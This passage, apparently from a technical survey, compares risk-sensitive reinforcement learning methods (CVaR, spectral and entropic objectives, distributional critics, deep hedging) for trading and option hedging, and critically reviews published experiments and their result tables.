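| 16 | trade | trade | 14 | −12 | −2.7 |

The first four columns do not depend on the tail level α. The developer uses α only to compare thresholds, so the same set of solutions works for every α. At α = 75%, the best threshold is 10, at which the agent trades only after a loss.

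### Bäuerle and Ott's method and its cost

*Beyond CVaR* credits Bäuerle and Ott with turning this idea into a general method in 2011. It has four steps:

1. Add the P&L so far to the state.
2. For a threshold b, calculate how far the final P&L falls short of b in every possible state on the last day.
3. Work backwards one day at a time, choosing in each state the trade with the smallest average shortfall.
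4. Compute the score at the start, repeat for other thresholds, and keep the policy with the best score.

In the notation of Cherrat and colleagues, steps 2 and 3 are

$$V_T^b(s)=\max\big(b-W-g(s),\,0\big),\qquad V_t^b(s)=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}^b(s')\big]$$

where W is the P&L so far and g the cash from settling and closing all positions. The threshold and the P&L appear only as b − W, the amount the agent still needs. A single table indexed by that amount therefore covers all thresholds. With discounting, the amount is (b − W)/c, where W is the discounted P&L so far and c the discount factor reached by that date.

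Tracking the amount still needed adds a dimension to the state. If the developer divides that amount into 200 levels, a problem with 1,000 combinations of market state and position grows to 200,000 states a day. A table can handle this for one share and one option, but a market with several contracts and changing volatility has too many states for any table, so the developer has to use a neural network instead.

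The network then needs training examples for unusual levels of P&L, such as a large loss early in the period. If the trader is too small to move prices, past P&L doesn't affect the next price change. A developer can then create these examples with little computation by reusing each simulated step with many different values of W.

Mixtures of CVaR take more computation because each level has its own threshold. With 100 candidate values for each threshold, there are 5,050 ordered pairs for two levels and 171,700 ordered triples for three. A smooth spectral measure needs infinitely many thresholds. According to *Beyond CVaR*, Bäuerle and Glauner approximated them with a piecewise linear function and searched for the best one by global optimisation.

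### Dynamic programming with return distributions

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the approach from average shortfalls to whole return distributions. Their agent tracks a number called the stock, which changes with each reward r:

$$c_{t+1}=\frac{c_t+r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

To control shortfalls below b, the developer starts the stock at −b. In the two-day example with b = −4, the stock starts at 4 and drops to −6 after a loss of 10. This is the same amount as before with the sign reversed, and the agent needs to gain 6 to bring the stock back to zero.

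For every state and level of stock c, the agent stores the distribution of the future return G. It picks the action for which c + G scores best and passes that action's distribution back one step. If the episode has a fixed end, the score is optimal once the number of updates reaches the number of steps. Even then, the distributions may keep changing when actions tie.

This works only for some objectives. Ávila Pires and colleagues give three conditions:

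- Indifference to mixtures: if one plan scores at least as well as another in every state the agent might reach, it must also do so before the agent knows which state that will be.
- Indifference to the discount factor: multiplying the outcomes of two plans by γ must not reverse their ranking.
- Lipschitz continuity, needed only for discounted problems without a fixed end: the change in the score must be at most a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the distributions.

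CVaR fails the first condition, as it does time consistency. The average of any fixed function of the final P&L meets the first condition, which is why the developer has to fix the threshold first. Average shortfall also meets the second condition because it shrinks in proportion to the outcomes. The exponential function behind the entropic utility meets the second condition only when γ is 1, since an agent with a constant λ is less cautious about smaller amounts.

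Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the first two conditions are necessary. If an objective violates either, there is a decision problem in which an agent knows an optimal return distribution for every state, picks the action that looks best, and still ends up with a suboptimal policy. They do not settle whether the third condition is necessary, but they show how an agent can fail without it. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the probability of a positive return, and each day it can either wait or take a profit of 1 and stop. A discounted profit is still positive however late it comes, so waiting one more day always looks just as good, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never takes the profit.

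A trading episode with a fixed end and γ = 1 avoids the last two conditions. The method can then optimise the average of any function of the final P&L, including the probability of reaching a target and the squared distance from it. Ávila Pires and colleagues also combined the stock with QR-DQN, and in the video game Pong a single trained agent could aim for different scores depending on its starting stock. In the same way, one trading agent could handle many thresholds, and therefore many levels of CVaR.

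### Static spectral agents

For a mixture of CVaR levels, a function h of the final P&L z replaces the single shortfall:

$$h(z)=\sum_k m_k\Big[q_k+\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\min(z-q_k,\,0)\Big]$$

Here m_k is the share of CVaR at level α_k in the mixture, and q_k is the α_k-quantile of the total P&L. With equal shares of CVaR at the 10% and 50% levels, one more euro is worth 6 if the total is below the 10% quantile, 1 if it is between the two quantiles, and 0 if it is above the 50% quantile.

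QR-SRM, the algorithm in *Beyond CVaR*, avoids a search over thresholds by setting h from the quantiles of the current estimate of the return distribution at the start of the period. With h fixed, it trains QR-DQN on the enlarged state, choosing the action with the highest average of h(W + cG). It then updates h from the new policy's return distribution and repeats. The inputs and the rule for choosing actions differ from those in QR-DQN, but the training loss is the same.

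With exact calculations, the score never falls from one round to the next, but it can stop rising before it reaches the optimum. In the two-day example, an agent that starts by holding cash keeps holding it, which can also happen under Lim and Malik's changed rule. Searching over all starting thresholds prevents this problem for plain CVaR, but *Beyond CVaR* rejects the equivalent search for spectral measures as impractical. A simple precaution is to train from several starting policies, including a risk-neutral one.

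The return distribution also shows how the agent's caution changes over time. At any date, the effective tail level is the share of remaining outcomes that would leave the total at or below its original quantile. In one worked example, the agent starts with 70% of the weight on CVaR at 40% and 30% on CVaR at 80%. One step later, in one state, the levels are 50% and 87%, with weights of 73% and 27%. In the other state, they are 25% and 70%, with weights of 62.5% and 37.5%. A risk manager could use such figures to check why an agent has become bolder. *Beyond CVaR* uses them only for explanation because Hau and colleagues found a flaw in choosing policies this way.

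The main trading test simulates an asset whose price tends to return to its average. The table shows results over several training runs, with the per-state rule for comparison.

| Agent and objective | Average | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, average | 1.40 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| QR-SRM, average | 1.43 | 0.03 | −1.36 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| Per-state rule, CVaR at 50% | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
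| QR-SRM, CVaR at 20% | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Per-state rule, CVaR at 20% | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| QR-SRM, half average and half CVaR at 20% | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |

At 50%, QR-SRM has almost twice the CVaR of the per-state rule. At 20%, the per-state rule has a slightly better CVaR, though the difference is only about one standard deviation across runs, and its average profit is more than a quarter lower than QR-SRM's. QR-SRM trained on the mixed objective has no clear advantage either, scoring 0.22 on that objective while the per-state rule at 50% scores 0.23.

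The agents in the first two rows both maximise the average, but their CVaRs at 50% differ by 0.27, about twice the gap between QR-SRM and the per-state rule at that level. Some of the differences in the table therefore probably come from the training process rather than the objective.

CVaR alone has another weakness, known as "blindness to success". Above the quantile, h is flat, so the agent learns nothing from differences between good outcomes. In the two-day example at α = 50%, it has no reason to trade after a gain, although the trade earns 2 on average, unless the objective also gives some weight to the mean. In a spacecraft-landing game, Lunar Lander, with random wind, the objective with equal weight on the mean and CVaR gave an average score of 31.7 and a CVaR at 20% of −2.9. QR-DQN had a similar average, 32.7, but a much lower CVaR, −24.8. The CVaRs varied by more than 20 points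 between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Continuous trades and recorded data

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* extends the method to trades of any size. Its deterministic version, TD3-SRM, adds a quantile critic, the enlarged state and the function h to TD3, an established actor-critic method. The actor follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\big(F(W+cG)\big)\,\nabla_a G\big]\Big]$$

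where F gives the rank of a total outcome in the distribution for the whole period, and w is the spectral weight at that rank. D4PG-QR, by contrast, ranks each outcome only among those still possible from the current state. With CVaR as the objective, TD3-SRM therefore gives weight only to large further losses when the agent is well ahead, and to small gains as well when it is well behind.

The convergence proof covers finite problems and a stochastic version, AC-SRM. The score again never falls, and for parameterised policies the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero, possibly at a local optimum. The experiments used 50 quantiles and updated h every 500 steps. With 50 quantiles, ten fall below a tail level of 20% but only about one falls below the Basel level of 2.5%, so a bank would need many more.

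In a mean-reverting market, TD3-SRM and a soft actor-critic with the per-state rule reached similar CVaRs at 20%, but TD3-SRM earned more on average. A second comparison changed only how TD3 applied the risk measure, and the per-state version again earned less on average at more cautious settings. The choice of base algorithm can matter more than the risk measure. In a simulated HIV treatment, TD3 trained on a mixture of mean and CVaR had a CVaR at 10% of 53.8, against 30.8 for the soft actor-critic with the per-state rule. TD3 with no risk measure scored 44.6, so the base algorithm accounts for more than half of the gap.

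TD3BC-SRM learns from a fixed record of past trades and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The market test used a fund tracking the S&P 500, a gold fund and cash, with prices from 2005 to 2024. The first 80% of the data was for training and the rest for testing. Each episode lasted 63 trading days, and trading cost 0.25% of the amount traded. The recorded trades came from a TD3 agent that maximised profit. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and the TD3 agent scores 100.

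| Policy on test data | Average | CVaR at 20% | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, no risk measure | 100.0 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 40% mean, 60% CVaR | 94.3 | 11.7 | 0.76 |
| 20% mean, 80% CVaR | 84.5 | 30.7 | 0.46 |
| CVaR only | 87.4 | 33.2 | 0.86 |
| Equal weights | 89.0 | 40.8 | 1.08 |

In money terms, the average loss in the worst fifth of quarters was about 8% without a risk measure, 5% with 80% weight on CVaR, and under 4% for an equal-weight portfolio, with a third in each asset. This portfolio beat every learned policy on CVaR and the Sharpe ratio. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic* attributes this to the recorded trades, which contained few balanced portfolios for the agent to learn from. Results for CVaR alone varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 40.6. The equal-weight portfolio's reported drawdown, 3.6% from peak to trough, is hardly comparable with the others,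 because its average loss in the worst quarters was already about that large.

### Entropic recursion

The entropic utility needs neither a threshold nor the P&L so far. With γ at 1, its Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\,-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\lambda\,(R+V(s'))}\Big]$$

where s contains only the market and the position. An agent can also apply the utility to a critic that was trained without any risk preference. To find the gradient, Cherrat and colleagues weight each quantile z in proportion to exp(−λz). For trade B with λ at 0.1, the loss of 20 receives 53% of the weight, although its probability is 10%. These weights give the gradient but not the score. The weighted average of B's outcomes is −9.1, while its entropic utility is −3.28.

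A desk with a CVaR limit could run this simpler recursion with several values of λ and keep the policy with the best CVaR, but it may miss the optimal policy. In the two-day example, this approach works at α = 50%, where always trading is optimal, but fails at 75%. There, the best policy trades only after a loss, while an entropic agent makes the same choice whatever it has won or lost. The agent's best possible CVaR is therefore −2.7 instead of −2.0.

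### Gradients from ranked paths

Policy gradient methods skip the Bellman equation and adjust the policy directly from complete simulated paths. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic* cites Tamar and colleagues' work of 2015 for CVaR. The agent simulates a batch of periods, ranks them by total P&L, and takes the α-quantile as the threshold b. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max(b-X,0)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

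Only paths that end below b affect the update, which makes the actions on each of these paths less likely in proportion to the path's shortfall. The formula doesn't require derivatives of prices or rewards, so it works with any simulator and with discrete trades, but the policy must be stochastic.

The gradient estimates are very noisy. Suppose an agent in the two-day example trades on day two with probability p. At α = 50%, its CVaR is −10 + 2p, so the true gradient is 2. At p = 0.5, the threshold is −4. One path in eight ends at −12 and contributes −32, one in four ends at −10 and contributes +24, and the rest contribute 0. These contributions average 2, but their standard deviation is about 16, so estimating the gradient to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 6,700 paths.

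A critic can reduce this noise by subtracting the average shortfall expected in each state, which is 5 after a loss and 0 after a gain. The number of paths needed then drops to about 1,700. AC-SRM uses the same kind of correction. If the simulator is differentiable and trades can be of any size, the developer can instead differentiate each path's P&L directly, which usually gives a less noisy gradient.

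Cherrat and colleagues prove that each of these risk measures has a lower bound that is an ordinary average and has the same gradient at the current policy. Any policy that raises this bound raises the true score by at least as much, so a developer can keep the thresholds or weights fixed for several updates.

### Trading in continuous time

Xie (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, applies the threshold idea to agents that can trade at any moment. The method covers every risk measure of the form

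$$U(X)=\max_{\eta}\big\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X-\eta)]\big\}$$

where φ is a concave function. With φ(t) = min(t, 0)/α this is CVaR, with (1 − e^{−λt})/λ it is the entropic utility, and with t − λt²/2 it is the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. As in Bäuerle and Ott's method, the agent adds past rewards and the discount factor to the state, solves an ordinary problem, and searches over η.

Ordinary Q-learning fails when decisions are very close together in time, because an action lasting a fraction of a second barely changes the return. Xie's algorithm therefore learns the value of the state and, separately, the rate at which each action adds to or subtracts from it. After each simulated episode, the algorithm adjusts both functions to remove any predictable error in the change in value.

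The only test is a simulated one-year problem with two assets, no trading costs and unlimited short selling. The objective is the mean of final wealth minus half its variance, with an initial wealth of 1.

| Policy | Average gain | Standard deviation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each asset | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.217 |
| Learned | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.437 |
| Optimal | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.453 |

The learned policy comes close to the optimum, but Xie gave its functions the exact form of the known solution and left only eight parameters to learn. Xie describes the learned policy's volatility as slightly larger than the fixed portfolio's, although its standard deviation is nine times as high. Under Xie's formula, the optimal policy starts by holding about 5.4 times the budget in the faster-growing asset and shorting 4.4 times the budget of the other. No real trader could do this without large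 costs and margin calls. The continuous-time method has no demonstrated advantage for an agent that trades once a day.

### Choosing a method

If the market has only a few variables, Bäuerle and Ott's method finds the optimum up to grid error, and a developer can use it to check the other methods. If the entropic utility is acceptable, its recursion is simpler because it doesn't need past P&L. The remaining choices depend on the simulator, the size of trades and whether the risk preference may change.

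An agent that has learned to minimise shortfalls for a range of thresholds doesn't need retraining when only the CVaR level changes. Other preferences are harder to leave until after training, because a critic's distribution describes the policy used to train it. Cherrat and colleagues use such a critic to plan under preferences chosen later. The alternative is to train a separate policy for each preference on the same recorded data. For the offline methods in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic*, training took 10 to 20 minutes per million steps on a desktop computer.

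| Simulator | Risk preference | Trades | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable | Fixed | Continuous | Gradient through the simulated paths, weighted by rank |
| Not differentiable | Fixed | Continuous | TD3-SRM |
| Either | Fixed | Discrete | QR-SRM, or AC-SRM for a random policy |
| None, only recorded trades | Fixed | Continuous | TD3BC-SRM |
| Either | CVaR level chosen later | Discrete | QR-DQN with the stock, trained from many starting values |
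| Either | CVaR level chosen later | Continuous | Actor-critic with the amount still needed as an input |
| Either | Any spectral measure, chosen later | Either | One distributional critic with planning, or a new policy for each preference |

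## Hedging options: experiments in simulated markets

A trader who has sold an option can offset part of the risk by trading the underlying share, but usually needs other options, which cost more to trade, to reduce the rest. Simulated markets are useful for studying this trade-off because developers can generate as many price paths as they need for training and, in small problems, calculate the best possible hedge for comparison.

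### Delta, gamma and vega

Suppose a trader has sold a call option, the right to buy a share at 100, with 30 days left to run. The share price is 100 and its volatility is 20% a year. Black–Scholes, the standard pricing formula, values the option at 2.29. Three sensitivities, which traders call Greeks, describe how this value changes:

- Delta is the change in the option's value when the share price rises by 1. Here it is 0.51, so holding 0.51 shares offsets small price moves.
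- Gamma is the change in delta when the share price rises by 1. Here it is 0.07, so after a large move 0.51 shares is no longer the right amount.
- Vega is the change in the option's value when volatility rises by one percentage point, here 0.11.

With 0.51 shares, the trader loses only about 0.03 if the share price suddenly moves by 1 in either direction, but about 0.8 if it moves by 5. The trader also loses 0.57 if volatility rises from 20% to 25%. Shares have no gamma or vega, so only another option can reduce these two losses. The choice of option matters because one with 90 days left has 1.7 times the vega of a 30-day option but only 0.6 times the gamma.

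According to Cao and colleagues, traders usually have to bring delta close to zero every day but can decide, within set limits, how much gamma and vega to keep.

### Deep hedging

*Deep hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to hedge without a critic. The network takes the market state and the current position and outputs the next position. In each training step, the network trades along a batch of simulated price paths. The training algorithm then differentiates through the simulator to find how each network parameter affects a risk measure of the final P&L, and adjusts all parameters at once.

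Under CVaR at 10%, the update depends on the worst tenth of the paths. For the seller of a call, these are mostly paths on which the share price rose steeply. If the price rose from 100 to 115, one more share bought at 100 would have gained 15 minus trading costs, so the update makes the network buy more in that situation.

The method accepts any convex risk measure, such as CVaR or the entropic utility. A convex measure never assigns a mix of two positions more risk than the weighted average of their separate risks. The method can also handle trading costs, limited liquidity and risk limits. Buehler and colleagues tested it with trading costs in the Heston model, in which volatility fluctuates. It outperformed the standard hedge, which assumes a market without such frictions.

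Deep hedging is a strong alternative to any distributional critic, because it optimises risk over the whole period and so avoids the error of the per-state rule. Its two main weaknesses are that it needs a differentiable simulator and that the developer has to train a new network for each risk preference. Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022), in a later paper also titled *Deep Hedging*, partly remove the second weakness by giving the network the risk aversion λ as an input, so that one network covers many values of λ. Their critic predicts the entropic utility rather than a distribution, so it cannot supply a CVaR.

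### A portfolio of client options

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, clients bring the trader options at random times, averaging one a day. Each option covers 100 shares, runs for 60 days, and is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. The share starts at $10 with a volatility of 30%, which makes a client option worth about $60. Every day the agent decides how much of a new at-the-money call (one with an exercise price equal to the share price) to trade. The trader then buys or sells shares, at no cost, until delta is zero. Option trades cost 0.5%, 1% or 2% of their value, and the episode ends after 30 days.

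The agent chooses a fraction of the largest permitted hedge. Each trade must leave gamma or vega between zero and its previous level, which prevents the agent from speculating. Cao and colleagues trained D4PG-QR agents on three objectives: the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, VaR at 5% and CVaR at 5%. For a normal distribution, the first objective equals the 5% quantile.

The table gives the 5% CVaR of the 30-day P&L, in dollars, over 5,000 test scenarios. In the first three rows, volatility is constant, so there is no vega risk. In the others, it fluctuates and tends to rise when the share price falls.

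| Volatility | Hedging option | Cost | Delta only | Delta and gamma | Delta and vega | Agent | Gamma / vega hedged by agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30 days | 0.5% | −36.6 | −7.1 | – | −6.8 | 79% / – |
| Constant | 30 days | 1% | −36.6 | −11.6 | – | −10.0 | 60% / – |
| Constant | 30 days | 2% | −36.6 | −21.1 | – | −15.4 | 29% / – |
| Random | 30 days | 0.5% | −52.9 | −27.5 | −62.8 | −26.1 | 73% / 16% |
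| Random | 30 days | 1% | −52.9 | −31.6 | −69.9 | −26.8 | 42% / 10% |
| Random | 30 days | 2% | −52.9 | −39.8 | −84.4 | −31.6 | 27% / 7% |
| Random | 90 days | 0.5% | −52.9 | −32.0 | −20.2 | −18.2 | 26% / 63% |
| Random | 90 days | 1% | −52.9 | −42.6 | −27.2 | −24.6 | 12% / 31% |
| Random | 90 days | 2% | −52.9 | −65.1 | −42.1 | −32.6 | 9% / 16% |

The agent's advantage grows with the cost of trading. Under constant volatility, its CVaR is 5% better than that of full gamma hedging at a cost of 0.5%, and 27% better at 2%. It does better because it hedges less when hedging is expensive, which the fixed rules cannot do. It also adapts to the instrument, reducing mostly gamma with 30-day options and mostly vega with 90-day ones. Results for the other two objectives are similar, with one exception. With random volatility, 30-day options and a cost of 0.5%, the agent trained on VaR has a VaR of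 −19.3, slightly worse than the −19.2 of delta-gamma hedging.

The fixed rules are weak baselines because they either remove a risk completely every day or leave it unhedged. Cao and colleagues also tried a rule that hedges gamma only when it exceeds a limit of 10% of the largest exposure in the simulation. At a cost of 2% under constant volatility, this rule has a CVaR of −17.4, so it achieves almost two thirds of the agent's improvement over daily gamma hedging without any learning. At the lower costs it does no better than daily hedging, but Cao and colleagues did not adjust the limit to the cost. They also did not compare their agent with deep hedging.

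The agent's state contains the share price and the gamma and vega of the portfolio and the hedging option, but not the P&L so far or the number of days left. D4PG-QR therefore improves the CVaR of future P&L from each state rather than the 30-day CVaR in the table, and the best policy for the full 30 days may score higher.

The robustness tests use random volatility, 90-day options and a cost of 1%. Cao and colleagues trained agents with the wrong value for one parameter of the price model, then tested them in a market with the correct value. The table shows the resulting CVaR at 5%, with the value used in training given in brackets.

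| Parameter | Much too low | Too low | Correct | Too high | Much too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of volatility | −32.8 (0) | −25.9 (0.15) | −24.6 (0.3) | −23.0 (0.45) | −23.5 (0.6) |
| Initial volatility | −29.8 (10%) | −27.1 (20%) | −24.6 (30%) | −23.4 (40%) | −25.0 (50%) |

Cao and colleagues call the hedges fairly robust, and overestimating risk does little harm beyond raising trading costs. But underestimating it is more serious. The agent trained on the assumption of constant volatility has a CVaR of −32.8, worse than the −27.2 of simple delta-vega hedging. An agent trained on a calm market could therefore perform worse than a standard hedging rule.

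In the same table, two agents trained on the wrong volatility of volatility beat the one trained on the correct value, by up to 1.6. Either results vary by about that much between training runs, or improving the CVaR from each state is a poor substitute for improving the 30-day CVaR. The agent's lead over delta-vega hedging in this market is only 2.6, and Cao and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs.

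### Notes with barriers and options on averages

Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging Beyond the Mean*, applied the same algorithm to a more complicated product, an autocallable note. Such a note pays regular interest but ends early if an index is high enough on certain observation dates. Their note runs for up to seven years and is tied to an index of US regional banks. It pays 0.95% a month as long as the index is no more than 35% below its starting level, and twice a year the bank repays the note early if the index is at or above its starting level. At maturity, investors get their principal back unless the index has fallen by more than 35%. Near an observation date, a small move in the index can determine whether the bank has to pay, so delta and gamma change abruptly.

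The agent hedges once a month for a bank that has sold one note. When trained on VaR at 5%, it chose the maximum hedge in every state and so reproduced delta-gamma hedging. Sharma and colleagues then tried several other objectives and settled on the average of the 5% and 95% quantiles of the P&L. The table shows results over 5,000 simulated episodes with trading costs of 2%. A digital option pays a fixed amount if the price passes a set level, and an American option lets its holder exercise early.

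| Strategy | Average | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | CVaR at 5% | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta only | −12.1 | 10.4 | −34.1 | −42.9 | −2.6 |
| Delta and gamma | −10.2 | 9.0 | −28.1 | −36.1 | −1.2 |
| Agent with digital options | −4.0 | 13.1 | −27.2 | −39.2 | 12.6 |
| Agent with American options | −3.8 | 13.5 | −22.6 | −32.0 | 20.8 |

The new objective is not risk-averse, because an extra dollar at the 95% quantile raises it as much as one at the 5% quantile. For a symmetric distribution, it equals the mean. So both agents have much higher averages and upper quantiles than the fixed rules, but also larger standard deviations. With digital options, the agent's CVaR is worse than that of delta-gamma hedging. The agents also hedged 2.6 to 3.5 times the portfolio's gamma on average, where 1 would be a full hedge. They were probably taking a position of their own, so part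 of their profit may come from speculation.

Sharma and colleagues got clearer results when they repeated the client-option experiment with ordinary American options. At a cost of 2%, the agent hedged about 30% of gamma, close to the figure Cao and colleagues reported. At the same cost, its CVaR at 5% was −14.4 when clients could exercise early, compared with −18.4 for delta-gamma hedging.

Özsoy (2025), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning on Path-dependent Options*, uses a distributional method to price options rather than hedge them, so no agent takes actions. The method learns the payoff distribution of an Asian option, whose payoff depends on the average share price over the option's life. The state consists of the share price, the average so far and the date. The method learns 50 quantiles of the distribution from 10,000 simulated one-year paths.

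Özsoy capped payoffs because extreme ones destabilised training. For a share at 105, an exercise price of 100 and a cap of 10, the learned price is 5.65, compared with 5.25 from a separate simulation of 100,000 paths. With a cap of 20, the learned price is 9.95 and the simulated price is 7.65, an error of 30%. Averaging 10,000 payoffs between 0 and 20 has a standard error of at most 0.1, so for a single price the distributional method is much less accurate than the ordinary simulation it learns from. It may have the advantage of giving a distribution for every later state without a new simulation, but the draft does not test how accurate those distributions are.

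### A market with known best hedges

Cherrat and colleagues chose a problem small enough that the best hedge can be calculated almost exactly. The agent has sold one call option with 30 days to run and an exercise price equal to the current share price. It can trade only the share, at ten or thirty dates, and pays a trading cost of 1% of the amount traded. In the client-option experiment, by contrast, shares were free to trade and options were expensive.

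The experiments use three price models with the same yearly variance. The first is Brownian motion, the standard random walk, with a constant volatility of 20%. The second is the Heston model. The third is the Merton model, which adds sudden jumps to the random walk. A jump occurs on about one path in thirteen and lowers the price by about 5% on average.

Scores are percentages of the share price and exclude the premium the seller receives. A score of −4.2 means the seller would need a premium of 4.2% to bring the score to zero. The Black–Scholes value is only about 2.3%, so trading costs and the remaining risk add substantially to the premium the seller needs.

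To find the best hedge for each risk measure, Cherrat and colleagues worked backwards in time on a grid of prices and positions. For CVaR, the grid also included the amount still needed to reach the threshold. They then ran these reference hedges on 200,000 test paths. For most measures under Brownian motion at ten dates, the grid value and the simulated score agree to within 1%. Several other reference hedges failed this check or were not checked, including those for CVaR in the Heston model and for λ = 50 in the Merton model. Learned hedges can therefore score slightly above them.

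Under the entropic utility, the best hedge is to leave the position alone while it stays within a band and otherwise trade to the nearer edge. The band narrows as λ grows, and the number of trades over ten dates rises from 1.8 at λ = 10 to 4.7 at λ = 50.

Under CVaR, the best hedge also depends on past P&L. When the share price is above the exercise price, the best position under CVaR at 10% ranges from almost 0 to almost 0.9 shares, depending on the amount still needed. A trader who is far behind holds the least, because only the average outcome then matters and hedging costs lower it.

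A hedge that applies CVaR again at each date cannot make this adjustment. Cherrat and colleagues calculated such a hedge and scored it on the total P&L. It scored −4.55 at α = 50%, against −4.20 for the best hedge, and −5.54 at α = 10%, against −5.11. Both scores are 8.4% worse than the best hedge's, which is about half the gap between the best hedge and plain delta hedging. No learning is involved, so the whole shortfall comes from the nested objective.

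### How close learned hedges come

Cherrat and colleagues compared three main ways to train a policy:

- Policy search is deep hedging with a choice of risk measures. It differentiates the P&L of each path and has no critic.
- The policy gradient method does not differentiate the P&L. It runs each price path twice, once with random changes to the trades and once without, and reinforces the changes that improved the result. It has no critic either.
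- The actor-critic method runs each path only once. A distributional critic, trained without a risk preference, estimates how good the result should have been.

All three methods use the enlarged state for CVaR and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The table shows how far each method falls short of the reference after 512 training steps, with ten trading dates. Each figure is the median of three runs.

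| Market and measure | Policy search | Policy gradient | Actor-critic | Delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian, CVaR at 50% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Brownian, CVaR at 10% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 17% |
| Brownian, entropic, λ = 25 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Brownian, entropic, λ = 50 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 17% |
| Merton, CVaR at 50% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Merton, CVaR at 10% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 9% |
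| Merton, entropic, λ = 25 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 34% |
| Merton, entropic, λ = 50 | 0.7% | 13.3% | 12.8% | 107% |

With 2,048 steps, policy search comes within 2% of the reference in all twelve combinations of market and measure. With thirty dates, it stays within 2.8% wherever a reference exists. Beating the delta hedge is much weaker evidence that policy search works well. The delta hedge rebalances at every date regardless of cost, so at α = 50% under Brownian motion it scores −4.96, below the −4.59 of a seller who never hedges. With thirty dates, the delta hedge's score falls to −5.74, while that of policy search improves slightly.

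The large gaps in the last row come from the jumps, which concentrate the entropic weight on a few paths. When the simulator produced jumps five times as often and gave them correspondingly less weight, the policy gradient's gap fell from 10.0% to 1.9% after 2,048 steps.

Cherrat and colleagues also scored each hedge under measures it was not trained for. The table shows the results for policy search under Brownian motion. The mixture weights CVaR at 1% and CVaR at 10% equally.

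| Trained on | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 10% | Mixture | Wang, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 50% | −4.22 | −7.46 | −9.34 | −5.30 |
| CVaR at 10% | −4.57 | −5.25 | −5.70 | −4.73 |
| Mixture | −4.64 | −5.31 | −5.64 | −4.75 |
| Wang, a = 1 | −4.45 | −5.35 | −5.84 | −4.66 |

Each hedge scores best under the measure it was trained for, here and in the other two markets. A desk that trains for CVaR at 50% and then has to meet a limit at 10% scores 42% worse than if it had trained for 10%, while the opposite mistake worsens the score by only 8%. If the limit may change, training for the deeper tail is therefore safer.

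### Whole lots and fixed fees

Real traders often have to trade in whole lots and pay a fixed fee per trade. In a second problem, the agent can change its position only in steps of 0.1 shares, and each trade incurs a fixed fee of 0.05% of the share price plus 0.2% of the amount traded. A slight change in the network's output usually has no effect on the P&L, but occasionally it moves the position by 0.1 shares. The gradient used in policy search accounts for neither the rounding nor the fixed fee.

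The scores below are for thirty dates under Brownian motion, after 2,048 steps.

| Risk measure | Reference | Policy search | Policy gradient | Actor-critic | Rounded delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 50% | −3.25 | −3.57 | −3.42 | −3.41 | −4.02 |
| CVaR at 10% | −3.83 | −4.13 | −4.07 | −4.00 | −4.68 |
| Entropic, λ = 25 | −2.77 | −3.09 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −3.62 |
| Entropic, λ = 50 | −2.89 | −3.18 | −2.98 | −2.99 | −3.67 |

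The actor-critic method now beats policy search under every measure, mostly because it does not differentiate the P&L. The policy gradient method doesn't either, and it does almost as well without a critic. The critic makes a consistent difference only for CVaR at 10%, where it reduces the gap to the reference from 6.1% to 4.5%. This may be because few paths reach the worst tenth, and the critic allows a trade to be evaluated by its effect on the prospects at the next date rather than by the final result. When Cherrat and colleagues used the critic only as a baseline for the final result, the gap rose to 5.8%, which supports this explanation, but it remains tentative with three runs per setting.

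A distributional critic has a practical advantage in settings such as live trading, where traders cannot replay a price path. The policy gradient method needs a second run on the same path, while the actor-critic method needs only one run.

### One critic for preferences chosen later

The strongest argument for learning a distribution is that a desk can choose its risk measure afterwards. In the first of two tests of this, Cherrat and colleagues trained a critic with 64 quantiles on the results of one fixed hedge, without any risk preference, and used it to calculate nine risk measures at the start of the period. All nine values were too optimistic, by 0.6% to 3.8% for measures close to the mean and by 20% to 21% for the entropic utility with λ = 50.

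Part of the 12% error in CVaR at 1% probably comes from the number of quantiles. With 64 quantiles, each represents 1.6% of outcomes, so CVaR at 1% depends only on the lowest one. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026), which trains agents on real S&P 500 options, has the same problem with 99 quantiles. Only one lies in the worst 1%, so training on CVaR at that level would be the same as training on VaR, and the study includes no separate CVaR agent for it.

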